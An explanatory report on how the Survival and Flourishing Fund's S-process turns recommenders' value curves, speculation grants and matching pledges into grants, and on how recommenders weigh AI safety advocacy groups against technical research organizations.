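# How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process evaluates AI safety advocacy organizations

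## What is SFF, and whose judgement does it act on?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking program for organizations that work on humanity's long-term prospects, most of them concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its money has come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. Once or twice a year, a panel of outside evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, estimates what each applicant would achieve with extra money. Software then combines the estimates into recommended amounts, so Tallinn does not pick the grants one by one. SFF calls this procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process".

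Some applicants test AI models for dangerous behavior, while others want governments to forbid building certain models. The recommenders have to put a value on a dollar given to either kind. This is hard, and it matters a good deal who the recommenders are and what they think Tallinn wants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications so that donors can decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to human survival. BERI had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process. A sister organization, Survival and Flourishing Corp, writes SFF's software and runs its operations.

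### Tallinn's money and his reasons for delegating

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. He also co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which study or campaign on catastrophic risk, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a short biography from a Singapore government conference on AI. By 2020 he held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, according to Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020).

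In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge whose size depended on the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For 2024 he committed 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price of $2,100, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his actual grants for the year at $51 million. SFF is only one of the channels he gives through, and its two 2024 rounds came to about $24 million.

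He is also an investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has been uneasy about it. In an April 2023 interview with Semafor, *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*, he called Anthropic's new models too risky despite the company's precautions. He thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model.

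Tallinn has definite views, but he lets a committee decide his grants. The best-known explanation comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served as a recommender three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he argues that Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people the decisions weren't his. A rich donor who decides alone has to wonder whether everyone he talks to is after a grant, and Mowshowitz thinks this can spoil both friendships and the information the donor receives.

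That is a recommender's account of Tallinn's motive, and it fits individual grants better than the process as a whole. Tallinn mostly leaves the choice of organizations to others, but he keeps a large say in whose judgement counts. He helps SFF draw up the list of people to invite as recommenders, and he tells the software how far to defer to each of them. In the 2025 round he could also make final adjustments to the amounts, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without applications. Its members are Tallinn, SFF's advisors and two to five anonymous voters, according to SFF's description as reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

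He also publishes his priorities. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes them under two heads:

- **Restricting AI:** certification of data centers, speed limits, liability laws, labeling requirements, veto committees and off-switches.
- **Constructive work:** AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI, and controls built into hardware.

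Nearly everything under the first heading requires a legislature or regulator to act. Laboratory work can make an off-switch possible but can't force anyone to install it, and a liability law has to come through the political process. An applicant that lobbies for such rules therefore clearly fits Tallinn's stated priorities. The second heading leans toward engineering and research. The summary doesn't set a ratio between the two, and SFF adds that its assessors are free to support work outside the Funder's priorities and will sometimes do so.

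### From application to announcement

A round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 Main Round were due by April 22. Charities, university labs and companies could apply, but independent researchers needed a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on their behalf.

The same form serves as a request for a speculation grant, a fast grant that one person, called a speculator, can approve before the round begins. Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the speculators. For the 2026 Main Round, they had until May 6, two weeks after the application deadline. A speculation grant guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. Without one, they consider it only if a recommender adds it by hand, which SFF says is rare.

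For most applicants, the first judgement that counts is a single speculator's. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure covers only applications that reached the recommenders, so it is not an acceptance rate and doesn't show how many applications didn't get that far.

Recommenders must then at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, but SFF does not ask them to evaluate each one in full, because their time is limited. They enter their estimates in SFF's software, discuss them in meetings, and may revise them until the last meeting ends. Mowshowitz worked well over the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he had to rely a good deal on heuristics.

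The software then calculates recommended amounts from the recommenders' numbers and Tallinn's. SFF planned to announce the 2026 Main Round in September and pay out the money before the end of the year. A few recommended grants may fall through if Tallinn finds them too slow or awkward to pay. SFF may also publish a second list for other donors, as it did after the 2025 round in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends funding beyond the level Tallinn provided.

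### Who the recommenders are

SFF and the Funder, the donor whose money the round distributes, draw up a list of candidates, and SFF invites people from it. SFF's questions-and-answers page for 2026 lists no other criteria for the Main Round. For its smaller themed rounds, SFF looks for expertise in the theme.

Twelve recommenders served in 2024, and twelve in 2025. Half of the 2024 panel stayed anonymous. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names the other six, including Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Of those six, Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman served again in 2025. The newly named recommenders in 2025 included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.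 Scene Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* quotes an April 2026 post in which Alexander said he would be evaluating grants for SFF that year.

Because the panel changes, a group that did well one year may face judges with different views the next, and SFF warns applicants that past funding doesn't guarantee future funding. The turnover also makes trends hard to interpret. If advocacy groups get more money than they did the year before, that may be because their work improved or because the judges changed.

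Since 2024 the main round has had three panels, or tracks, each with its own recommenders and budget. These were the plans for 2026:

| Track | Recommenders | Planned budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20 million | Fairness, freedom and other values that SFF considers essential to survival and flourishing |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | Preventing concentrations of authority; uses of AI that strengthen liberty |
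| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | Uses of AI that empower the disempowered |

The Freedom Track's aims include protecting free speech, privacy and the self-government of separate territories. The Fairness Track covers monopolies over AI, discrimination, and giving the world's poorer majority a voice in how AI develops. Applicants can flag their work for either track, but all twelve recommenders receive every eligible application.

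In practice, the borders between tracks have been weak. In 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $13.99 million of recommendations, against an estimate of $2–4 million, while applications flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million. The Fairness Track recommenders accounted for $1.8 million, less than estimated. SFF conceded that recommenders had crossed between tracks so much that the distinctions meant less. A "Freedom Track" grant from that year therefore shows which three people valued the organization, but is little evidence that the organization works on freedom.

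In 2026 SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has a planned budget of $2–4 million and its own recommenders. SFF wants them to fund causes that earlier rounds may have passed over, so they matter little for AI advocacy.

### How much money

The yearly figures below are sums of the round totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, except the 2025 figure, which comes from the 2025 round's announcement.

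| Year | Rounds | SFF's advance estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 2 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |

The growth is less smooth than a comparison of 2019 with 2025 suggests. The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose grants Tallinn asked SFF to count. The 2024 total combines a $19.86 million general round with a $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. The 2025 figure of $34.92 million is what SFF expected to distribute, and part of it depended on recipients raising matching money from other donors.

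The total for every SFF round from the second half of 2022 through 2025 exceeded the top of SFF's estimated range. For 2026, SFF planned $20–40 million across all its rounds, including the theme rounds, but the Main Round alone reached $63.64 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was listed alongside Tallinn as a source of funds for that round.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder of AI safety than SFF. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400 million to the field in 2025, against roughly $35 million from SFF. But Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, whereas anyone who meets the formal conditions can apply to SFF. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

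### Advocacy, research and American tax law

An advocacy organization mainly works to change law, policy or public opinion, including by building a movement. A technical research organization mainly does research on making AI systems safe or on testing them. Many groups do both, so these definitions go by a group's main work. The French Center for AI Safety, for example, collaborates on research and teaches a university course, but also presses for international agreements on what AI must never do.

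Some groups fit neither description. Mowshowitz sorts his recommendations by type of work, and one category is for organizations that try to understand AI risk but don't focus on technical work or on influencing policy. He puts the AI Futures Project there, which does forecasting first, governance research second and policy engagement third. SFF's grant tables don't settle such cases, because they list the purpose of most grants as "general support". Anyone comparing advocacy with research in SFF's record has to classify the groups themselves, and careful people will classify some of them differently.

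Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity can offer donors a tax deduction, but lobbying may make up only a limited part of its work and it may not take sides in elections. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization may lobby without limit for its cause and may do some election work, as long as election work isn't its primary activity, but its donors generally get no deduction. A charity can still do plenty of advocacy, such as publishing policy research, briefing officials, campaigning to inform the public, and lobbying a little. A group that wants to spend most of its budget lobbying Congress to pass a bill needs to be a 501(c)(4).

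SFF's rules have favored charities. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited proposals as a speculator, he told readers that SFF required a registered charity in the US or the UK, so "no political advocacy groups". SFF has since loosened the geographic limit, but in its 2026 rules it still asks nonprofits for charity status or a sponsor that has it. However, the 2025 round included a recommended grant to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4) rather than a charity.

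SFF has looked for other donors to fill the gap. According to Mowshowitz, it especially wants American partners to help fund 501(c)(4) groups and other political organizations, and a donor can join a round as a Funder with $250,000. SFF probably wants American partners for legal reasons. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, which makes an Estonian's gift awkward for a group that may do election work. SFF also keeps its money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, and such accounts cannot easily pay organizations that are not charities. An advocacy group's chances at SFF can therefore depend on its tax status even before a recommender evaluates its work.

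## How do opinions become grant amounts?

For each applicant, recommenders enter what SFF calls a marginal value function rather than a grant size. This function estimates how much each additional dollar to the applicant would be worth. It appears on screen as a curve, with the dollars the applicant has received on the horizontal axis and the value of its next dollar on the vertical axis. The curve can't rise, so later dollars to an applicant never count for more than earlier ones.

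The units are arbitrary. A recommender who multiplied all their values by ten would send money to the same applicants, because the software only compares that person's values with one another. Mowshowitz, who first served in 2021, thought honest estimates for different applicants would differ by orders of magnitude, but nobody on that year's panel entered values that far apart, so in effect they ranked the applicants.

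Tallinn, as the Funder, also fills in curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. These curves set the recommenders' budgets. In 2021 the recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least. The gap had widened by 2025, when the three Freedom Track recommenders together directed nearly eight times as much as the three on the Fairness Track.

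Recommenders don't need to know their budgets in advance, because a full set of curves implies a list of grants for any budget. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes this as a competition in which recommenders show what they would do with every possible sum and the donor backs the most convincing recommenders.

Mowshowitz (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that the recommenders take turns once the budgets are set. On each turn, the software gives $1,000 of one recommender's budget to the applicant that recommender values most, given what everyone has already allocated. This continues until the budgets run out. A recommender with a conflict of interest can't fund the applicant concerned, but the others still can.

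Even then the amounts aren't final. According to SFF, a Funder may make last adjustments, as in 2025, and may also use information from the round to make grants that the S-process didn't endorse.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to direct and only two applicants, an advocacy group and a lab. They value the advocacy group's first dollar at 10 and the lab's first dollar at 8. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $400,000 for the advocacy group and $800,000 for the lab.

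The group receives the first $80,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 8. After that the money goes to both applicants, in proportions that keep the next dollar equally valuable at each. If the group ends with x thousand dollars and the lab with y thousand, then

10 − x/40 = 8 − y/100, and x + y = 300.

The solution is about $143,000 for the group and $157,000 for the lab. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other two rows changes one thing.

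| Case | Advocacy group | Lab | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommender with $300,000 | $143,000 | $157,000 | 6.4 |
| The group's claimed capacity doubles to $800,000 | $222,000 | $78,000 | 7.2 |
| A second recommender with $300,000 funds only the lab | $229,000 | $371,000 | 4.3 |

In the second row, the group has persuaded the recommender that it could use twice as much money. Its first dollar is worth the same as before, but its curve now falls half as fast, so its grant rises by more than half.

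In the third row, the group's capacity is back at $400,000, and a second recommender has joined who gives the group a value of zero. That person's $300,000 all goes to the lab and meets much of its need. The first recommender then values the next dollar to the lab less and moves about $86,000 to the group, so adding the second recommender increases the group's grant.

A committee that pooled its money and opinions would have decided differently. If the two recommenders agreed about the lab, and the software averaged their curves before distributing the whole $600,000, the group would get about $133,000.

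### One champion is enough

An applicant therefore needs at least one recommender who values it enough to fund it even if the others don't. SFF intends this and says the system generally favors things that at least one recommender is excited to fund. It also warns readers not to take the grants as the panel's average opinion. A contested advocacy group gains more from one enthusiastic recommender with a large budget than from a panel of mild supporters.

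The less money there is, the more enthusiastic an applicant's champion has to be. In the table's first row, a third applicant whose first dollar was worth 6 would get nothing, because the recommender's money runs out while the next dollar is still worth 6.4 elsewhere. With twice the budget, that applicant would get some money. In 2021, Mowshowitz saw that any one recommender given the full $9.6 million would have handed a good part of it back, so an applicant mostly had to convince someone that funding it was better than doing nothing. By 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, and he couldn't even fund all the ones he was most excited about.

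Turn-taking also gives recommenders a reason to be strategic. If two of them like the same group, whoever funds it first leaves the other with more money for their remaining favorites, so a recommender could hold back and let a colleague pay. Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for such tactics in 2021 but thought his fellow recommenders had resisted them.

SFF has added a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocates money according to the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. An applicant that most of the panel likes moderately can get money this way even if no recommender strongly favors it. Mowshowitz noted that this also gives recommenders a reason to enter sensible values for applicants they don't plan to fund. In 2025 the simulated recommender accounted for only about a tenth of the money recommended, $3.58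 million of $34.33 million.

### Useless and harmful count the same

A recommender who thinks a campaign will achieve nothing gives it a value of zero. One who thinks it will turn legislators against AI safety can do no more than withhold their own budget, and neither can stop a third recommender from funding it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and the group ends up doing things that most members think are mistakes.

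Mowshowitz considered it a serious flaw in the 2021 round that each of six people could fund projects the rest thought very harmful. Persuasion did help, since several applicants lost their likely funding after other recommenders objected. The panel also had an "ultimatum" for extreme cases, which he believed it would have used against at least one applicant, though he wasn't sure it would have worked.

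Under that year's original rules, any recommender could veto the public listing of a grant, but Tallinn would still pay it. The recommenders unanimously gave up this veto, preferring to publish every grant. Mowshowitz explained that anyone who didn't use their veto would seem to endorse the grant, so he would have felt obliged to use his.

SFF now lets recommenders publicly dissent from a grant, which warns other donors but doesn't reduce the grant. An asterisk in the list of recommendations means that a recommender wished to disendorse the grant, and two asterisks mean that at least two did. Only two recommendations in the 2025 list have asterisks.

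After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz proposed three changes to the procedure:

- Recommenders should be able to enter negative values for harm, and their colleagues should see them prominently.
- Each colleague should decide how much weight to give such a warning, and should separate being persuaded by it from deferring to someone they still disagree with.
- Applicants that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money should get their grants first, before the individual budgets come into play.

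He admitted that every mathematical fix he had tried created bad incentives. The recommenders' numbers share no common scale, so one person's −5 can't cancel another's +5. If it did, an objector who knew this could enter −500. The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly achieves his third proposal, because it sets aside money for applicants with broad support. It helps less with the first, because a zero lowers the average by the same amount whether the person who entered it expected failure or damage.

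### Large requests

In 2021 a recommender set only three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how much the line between those points curved. The line was straight by default, which rewarded applicants for asking for more, as in the second row of the table.

Mowshowitz gave the example of an organization that could use $200,000 well and had no plans beyond that. If a recommender ended the curve at $200,000, the last of those dollars would look almost worthless and the organization would get less. If the organization told a story about what it would do with $400,000, even just that it wouldn't have to raise money next year, it had a good chance of getting the full $200,000. A recommender could bend the curve to force the intended grant, but he considered that a hack.

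By 2024, recommenders could build the curve from several straight pieces, letting it stay high up to some amount and then drop. In the worked example, the recommender could value each dollar of the group's first $100,000 at 10 and every dollar after that at zero. The group would then get $100,000 whether it had asked for $400,000 or $800,000.

The recommenders were also more alert to inflated requests. Many applicants in 2024 asked for far more than they had ever spent, and Mowshowitz wondered whether his published advice was partly to blame. He went back over his evaluations to adjust for the size of each request, trying to reward modest ones. He guessed that asking for somewhat more still helped on average, but much less than before, and it had backfired with at least one recommender.

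A more flexible curve does not help a recommender who misunderstands it. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in that year's round whom commenters call Zach, describes an experienced colleague whose curves reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. The colleague extended some of them after Zach objected. Another recommender replied that he might be that colleague and that the numbers had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the criticism overall. Zach thought most errors of this kind were subtler and so harder to catch.

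### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which the Funder pays only if other donors give to the same organization. The applicant chooses the matching ratio, from 25 cents to $4 of the Funder's money for each outside dollar, as well as the deadline and how much it wants as an ordinary grant first.

In return, the software raises the recommenders' valuations of funding the applicant. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF's guide for applicants, describes the steps. The software first runs the whole allocation as if there were no pledges. For each applicant, it then estimates the combined value of the allocated money and the outside donations needed to claim the pledge, and divides this by the value of the allocated money alone. It multiplies every recommender's curve for that applicant by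 this ratio and runs the allocation again.

Suppose the advocacy group in the table's first row asks for all its money as a pledge that matches outside donations dollar for dollar. Its $143,000 would bring in another $143,000. If the software estimates that the group will raise the full amount, the two sums together are worth 1.57 times as much as the first alone, rather than twice as much, because later dollars count for less. Multiplying the group's curve by 1.57 gives it a pledge of about $217,000.

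A less generous matching ratio increases the pledge only slightly in this example. At 25 cents per outside dollar, the multiplier is 1.70 and the pledge is about $229,000. To collect all of it, the group would have to raise about $916,000, instead of the $217,000 required at one-to-one. In 2025, SFF recommended pledges to 29 organizations, 22 of which had chosen the one-to-one ratio. Pledges made up $9.71 million of that year's recommendations.

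SFF justifies the boost by arguing that a pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than a plain grant of the same size. This is true only if the pledge causes the extra donations. Under SFF's rules, any donation that arrives between the announcement and the deadline qualifies, even if the donor had promised it before the pledge or had never heard of the pledge. An organization with reliable donors can therefore get the boost for money it would have received anyway, while one with few other donors risks not raising enough qualifying donations.

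The recommenders may not have understood the system well. Zach writes that they heard the details only at the very end of the 2026 process, and he expected that several had left the settings at their defaults. If he is right, some of that year's pledges don't match what the recommenders wanted.

### Speculation grants

As of February 2025, SFF had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). Tallinn provides the money. In principle, a speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request.

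A speculation grant works as an advance on the amount recommended in the later round. SFF subtracts the grant from that amount and recommends any remainder. An applicant with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

After the round, SFF adjusts each speculator's budget according to how much the recommenders valued the grants that person had approved. SFF explains the formula through an imaginary speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the "Beta Institute":

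1. SFF subtracts the grant, leaving Alice with $150,000.
2. The software uses the recommenders' curves to value that $50,000. The most valuable dollar granted in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar as less. In the example, the grant comes to $33,000.
3. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the speculators' budgets together. SFF divides that sum by the total value of all their grants to get a multiplier, which is 3 in the example.
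4. Alice's budget grows by 3 × $33,000, or $99,000, and ends at $249,000.

Alice's budget only measures how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions, and none of the money is her own. With a multiplier of 3, she breaks even if the recommenders think her grant was, on average, a third as valuable as the best dollar in the round.

A speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has a reason to back whatever the next panel will like, usually without knowing who will be on it. If speculators expect recommenders to be unenthusiastic about advocacy, they have a reason to reject advocacy groups before any recommender sees them. But SFF tells speculators they may spend some or all of their budgets on things the S-process is unlikely to value.

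Five of the nine recommenders SFF named for 2025 were also on its public list of speculators that February, including Mowshowitz and Soares. When SFF settles a grant by a speculator who is also a recommender, it removes that person's valuations from the calculation so they can't evaluate their own grants.

Speculators also act as a filter, since applications rarely reach the recommenders without a speculation grant. In 2024 the grant had to be at least $10,000, and Mowshowitz, who also saw the requests as a speculator, thought the requirement had greatly raised the quality of the round. SFF's figure of over 95 percent counts only evaluated applications, so it doesn't measure an advocacy group's chance of getting through.

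SFF may rule some advocacy groups ineligible before it uses the curves, in which case a champion's high values can't help them. According to Zach, SFF has recently tried out eligibility policies, some of them meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. He found the policies confusing, and thought they wasted evaluators' time and risked losing good grants.

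## How do recommenders weigh advocacy against technical research?

Recommenders have no common unit of impact, so each compares lobbying groups with research labs according to their own theory of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it. A recommender who expects safety research to come too late will favor groups that want governments to slow AI companies down, while one who expects governments to regulate badly will favor the research. Recommenders are also spending another person's money. In 2021 Mowshowitz felt a tension between following his own worldview and guessing what Tallinn would want, because the funders seemed to be asking for both.

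Recommenders tend to rank applicants rather than enter values that are orders of magnitude apart, so they spread money more evenly between advocacy and research than their real beliefs might justify. In the worked example, first-dollar values of 10 for the advocacy group and 8 for the lab split the money almost evenly. A recommender who believed the group's first dollar was worth a hundred times the lab's would have to enter 800 for the group, which would then get all the money.

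### 2021: few good applications

In 2021, an applicant mostly had to pass a series of filters. Recommenders asked whether the work fit a cause they cared about, whether the plan would achieve anything, whether they could trust the applicant to carry it out, and whether it might backfire.

Applicants helped their chances a lot by telling a familiar story about their impact. Mowshowitz's example was a group that promised to write AI policy papers explaining that safe choices are good but expensive, perhaps mentioning the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides both lose by failing to cooperate. Recommenders tended to accept that this was at least something. They accepted claims about gaining influence in much the same way, though Mowshowitz doubted that the influence led to anything.

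He thought little of such papers. Several applicants seemed to be writing the same one, in which AI has an expensive "safety" button and someone should make developers press it. He conceded that a group might have to write that paper twenty times for different audiences before officials listened, but he didn't expect much to come of it. He was equally unimpressed by campaigns to raise awareness of nuclear war, because he couldn't see how they made a war less likely. Among the groups seeking access to people in power, he thought Alpenglow had the best case, but he believed that even there SFF had paid more than its fair share.

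He was much keener on the Topos Institute, whose mathematicians work on problems they think matter for AI safety. Everyone he asked vouched for them, and he later regretted not giving them more. But he didn't automatically favor technical work. Ought was building research tools on the language model GPT-3, and he feared they would speed up shallow research more than original thinking. After asking another researcher to explain the project and hearing his colleagues' views, he decided it would probably do more good than harm, though he was still confused about it.

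### 2024 and 2025: too many good applications

In 2024 Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate in about as much time as before. He read most of them once, looked at a few of the links, decided they were unlikely to meet his bar and entered a rough value. He usually spoke by phone for 30 to 60 minutes with the applicants he investigated most closely. Using Claude helped, but not enough to let him investigate most applications in more depth.

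He felt most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or a major achievement or excellent work that he could verify.

In both years he highly valued groups that influenced government or lab AI policies in directions he approved of. He also valued technical research outside the mainstream, especially agent foundations, which uses mathematics to study how goal-directed systems reason and act. He marked down programs that recruit and train new people, because existing organizations lacked money and he expected other recommenders to favor these programs. By 2025 he was a little less skeptical of them, noting that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to turn their shares into donations, which would make it more useful to have more people to fund.

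He also favored policy because he thought in 2024 that governments would soon settle the general direction of AI regulation, so money spent on influencing them would have less effect later. He kept funding research that might take many years to produce results, since he was unsure how much time was left, but he emphasized it less than he had in 2021.

He also considered who else would fund each applicant. He raised his values for applicants that other donors would find hard to understand, and lowered them for large grants to applicants with an easy case to make. He lowered his value for METR, which tests leading AI models for dangerous capabilities, because everyone else admired its work as much as he did and its budget was outgrowing SFF's. He did the same for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which needed more than his whole budget and was already well known. *The Big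 Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) gives a similar reason for looking only briefly at most research on the safety of machine-learning systems. A low value from him could therefore mean that he thought an organization was excellent but expected someone else to fund it.

### The evidence behind eight recommendations

After each of these rounds, Mowshowitz published a long list of organizations for other donors to consider, with a confidence level for each. "High" means he knows enough to be confident that the organization is at least a good choice. Even "low" is a positive rating, because he leaves out groups he wouldn't recommend. The table shows four groups that mainly do advocacy, followed by four that mainly do technical research.

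| Organization | Evidence he cites | Confidence in 2024 | Confidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | A public statement on AI risk; help with the California bill SB 1047; access to important people; successes that aren't public | High | High |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Ability to speak to Republicans; work on governing computing power; private information | High | High |
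| MIRI | Past accomplishments; a book that was at least a modest success | High | High |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK) | Endorsements from government advisers; a trusted contact with experience in the UK government | Medium | Low |
| METR | Its tests of leading AI models | High | High |
| Timaeus | Praise from three named researchers; signs that it has influenced leading labs' research | High | High |
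| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | *Gradual Disempowerment* and other recent work | Medium | High |
| Topos Institute | The mathematical ability of its staff | High | High |

Much of the best evidence for the advocacy groups is private, so readers can't check it. Mowshowitz writes that the Center for AI Safety has improved policy in ways that aren't public, and that he knows about only some of them. He also says he used confidential information to confirm that the Effective Institutions Project had helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab.

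The evidence for the research groups is more public, so another expert could read the papers and disagree, but he often took it on trust too. He admits that he isn't very good at judging papers directly, so he relied partly on experts' praise when evaluating Timaeus, which studies what goes on inside AI models. He also decided not to spend time on the details of one mathematical research agenda that he recommended with high confidence.

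Some policy work also has results that outsiders can check. The AI Standards Lab, which helps write safety standards, has had some of its work officially adopted. The French Center for AI Safety has had recommendations copied word for word into the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Such adoption is good evidence that officials used a group's work, but weaker evidence that the rules would otherwise have been worse or that the rules make AI safer.

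Crediting any one group with a policy change is hard. The UK government turned its attention to the most advanced AI models, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted, but Mowshowitz couldn't tell how much the Centre had contributed. He expected most think tanks to waste most of their money, even if one agreed with their causes, but thought a small group with the right contacts might achieve a lot. He therefore relied heavily on track records when evaluating policy work.

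Among the 2024 applications where he had no conflict of interest, Mowshowitz's favorite was the AI Futures Project, which doesn't fit neatly into either advocacy or technical research. The evidence at the time was mostly about its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and apparently given up most of his wealth to keep the right to criticize it. Mowshowitz became more confident in the group after taking part in its war game about AI development.

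The group then published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Mowshowitz says that the US Vice President read it and took it seriously, and that it improved public debate. Few research papers reach a reader with that much power. But Mowshowitz names no decision that the Vice President made differently, so this is strong evidence that the scenario got attention but much weaker evidence that it affected policy.

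His ratings of policy groups were also less stable than his ratings of technical groups. Of the 13 groups he classed under AI policy in 2024 that appear again in 2025, his confidence rose for three and fell for at least four. Of the 16 technical groups on both lists that were still doing technical research, it rose for two and fell for none. Some of the reasons had little to do with results. SaferAI, which works on European AI policy, dropped from high to low when its leader left to start a company. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, he cited its size, its moderate demands and a change of government in Britain. He also says he lowered his confidence somewhat when his information was out of date. Advocacy groups depend on relationships between their staff and officials, either of whom can leave, so last year's evidence may lose its value faster than a published proof does.

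### Harm, disagreement and delay

A donor who thinks a policy is bad should want the groups promoting it to fail. Mowshowitz tells readers not to fund an organization whose policies they oppose, however effective it is, and says this applies especially to AI advocacy. A recommender who disagrees with a campaign's aim may therefore count its successes against it.

However, he doesn't insist that groups agree with him on everything. He credits the Center for AI Safety with getting SB 1047 as far as it got before California's governor vetoed it. The bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. He is also enthusiastic about the Foundation for American Innovation, even though it employs Dean Ball, whom he considers perhaps the bill's most important opponent. He disagrees with the foundation about a lot, but it can reach Republicans who won't listen to most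 AI safety groups, and he thinks its work on governing computing power is strong. He has also recommended MIRI and PauseAI, which organizes protests for a halt to AI development, without sharing all their views. He thinks people who favor a halt should say so, but he advised donors who disagree with PauseAI to give elsewhere.

Mowshowitz's strongest objection in 2021 was to the AI Objectives Institute, the only funded applicant he considered actively harmful. It did some research on getting AI to do what people want, but he believed it also wanted to use AI to impose a political program. A co-founder replied that the group was trying to avoid taking political sides and had probably explained itself badly. Some of his fellow recommenders had a milder worry, that the institute would tie AI safety to one political camp. SFF's Fairness Track still funded the institute in 2024.

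Advocacy groups can also change direction after they receive a grant. Encode, a youth organization that helped with SB 1047, did a lot with volunteers and very little money. Mowshowitz recommends it with high confidence but warns that youth organizations tend to drift toward left-wing causes, and that Encode might shift its focus away from the most extreme risks.

Research grants can do harm as well, mainly by making AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. The 2021 recommenders agreed that speeding up the development of human-level AI was bad, but considered other scientific progress good. Mowshowitz has warned applicants that work on AI tends to increase its abilities, even when the aim is safety. Training programs carry a similar risk, because their graduates may go on to improve AI models at the leading labs.

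Technical research may never produce anything useful. Mowshowitz recommends Topos with high confidence while expecting its work to amount to nothing, because success would be very valuable and he sees little danger in failure. He worries that some mathematical research on AI safety will go unread or change nobody's behavior. Advocacy can be as much of a gamble. In 2024 he found it hard to back either abstract mathematics or policy campaigns that seemed far too ambitious but might just work. Donors who ask for new proof of success every year push both kinds of group toward low-risk projects.

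### The advantage of knowing the right people

Mowshowitz asked himself whether this way of judging favored insiders and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He had tried to correct for it but doubted he had done enough. Some outsiders might have persuaded him if he had had time to investigate them.

He had described the same problem in 2021. Insiders were more likely to hear about SFF and know what its recommenders wanted. A recommender who knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, could save hours of checking. Applicants with ties to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, also tended to get the benefit of the doubt.

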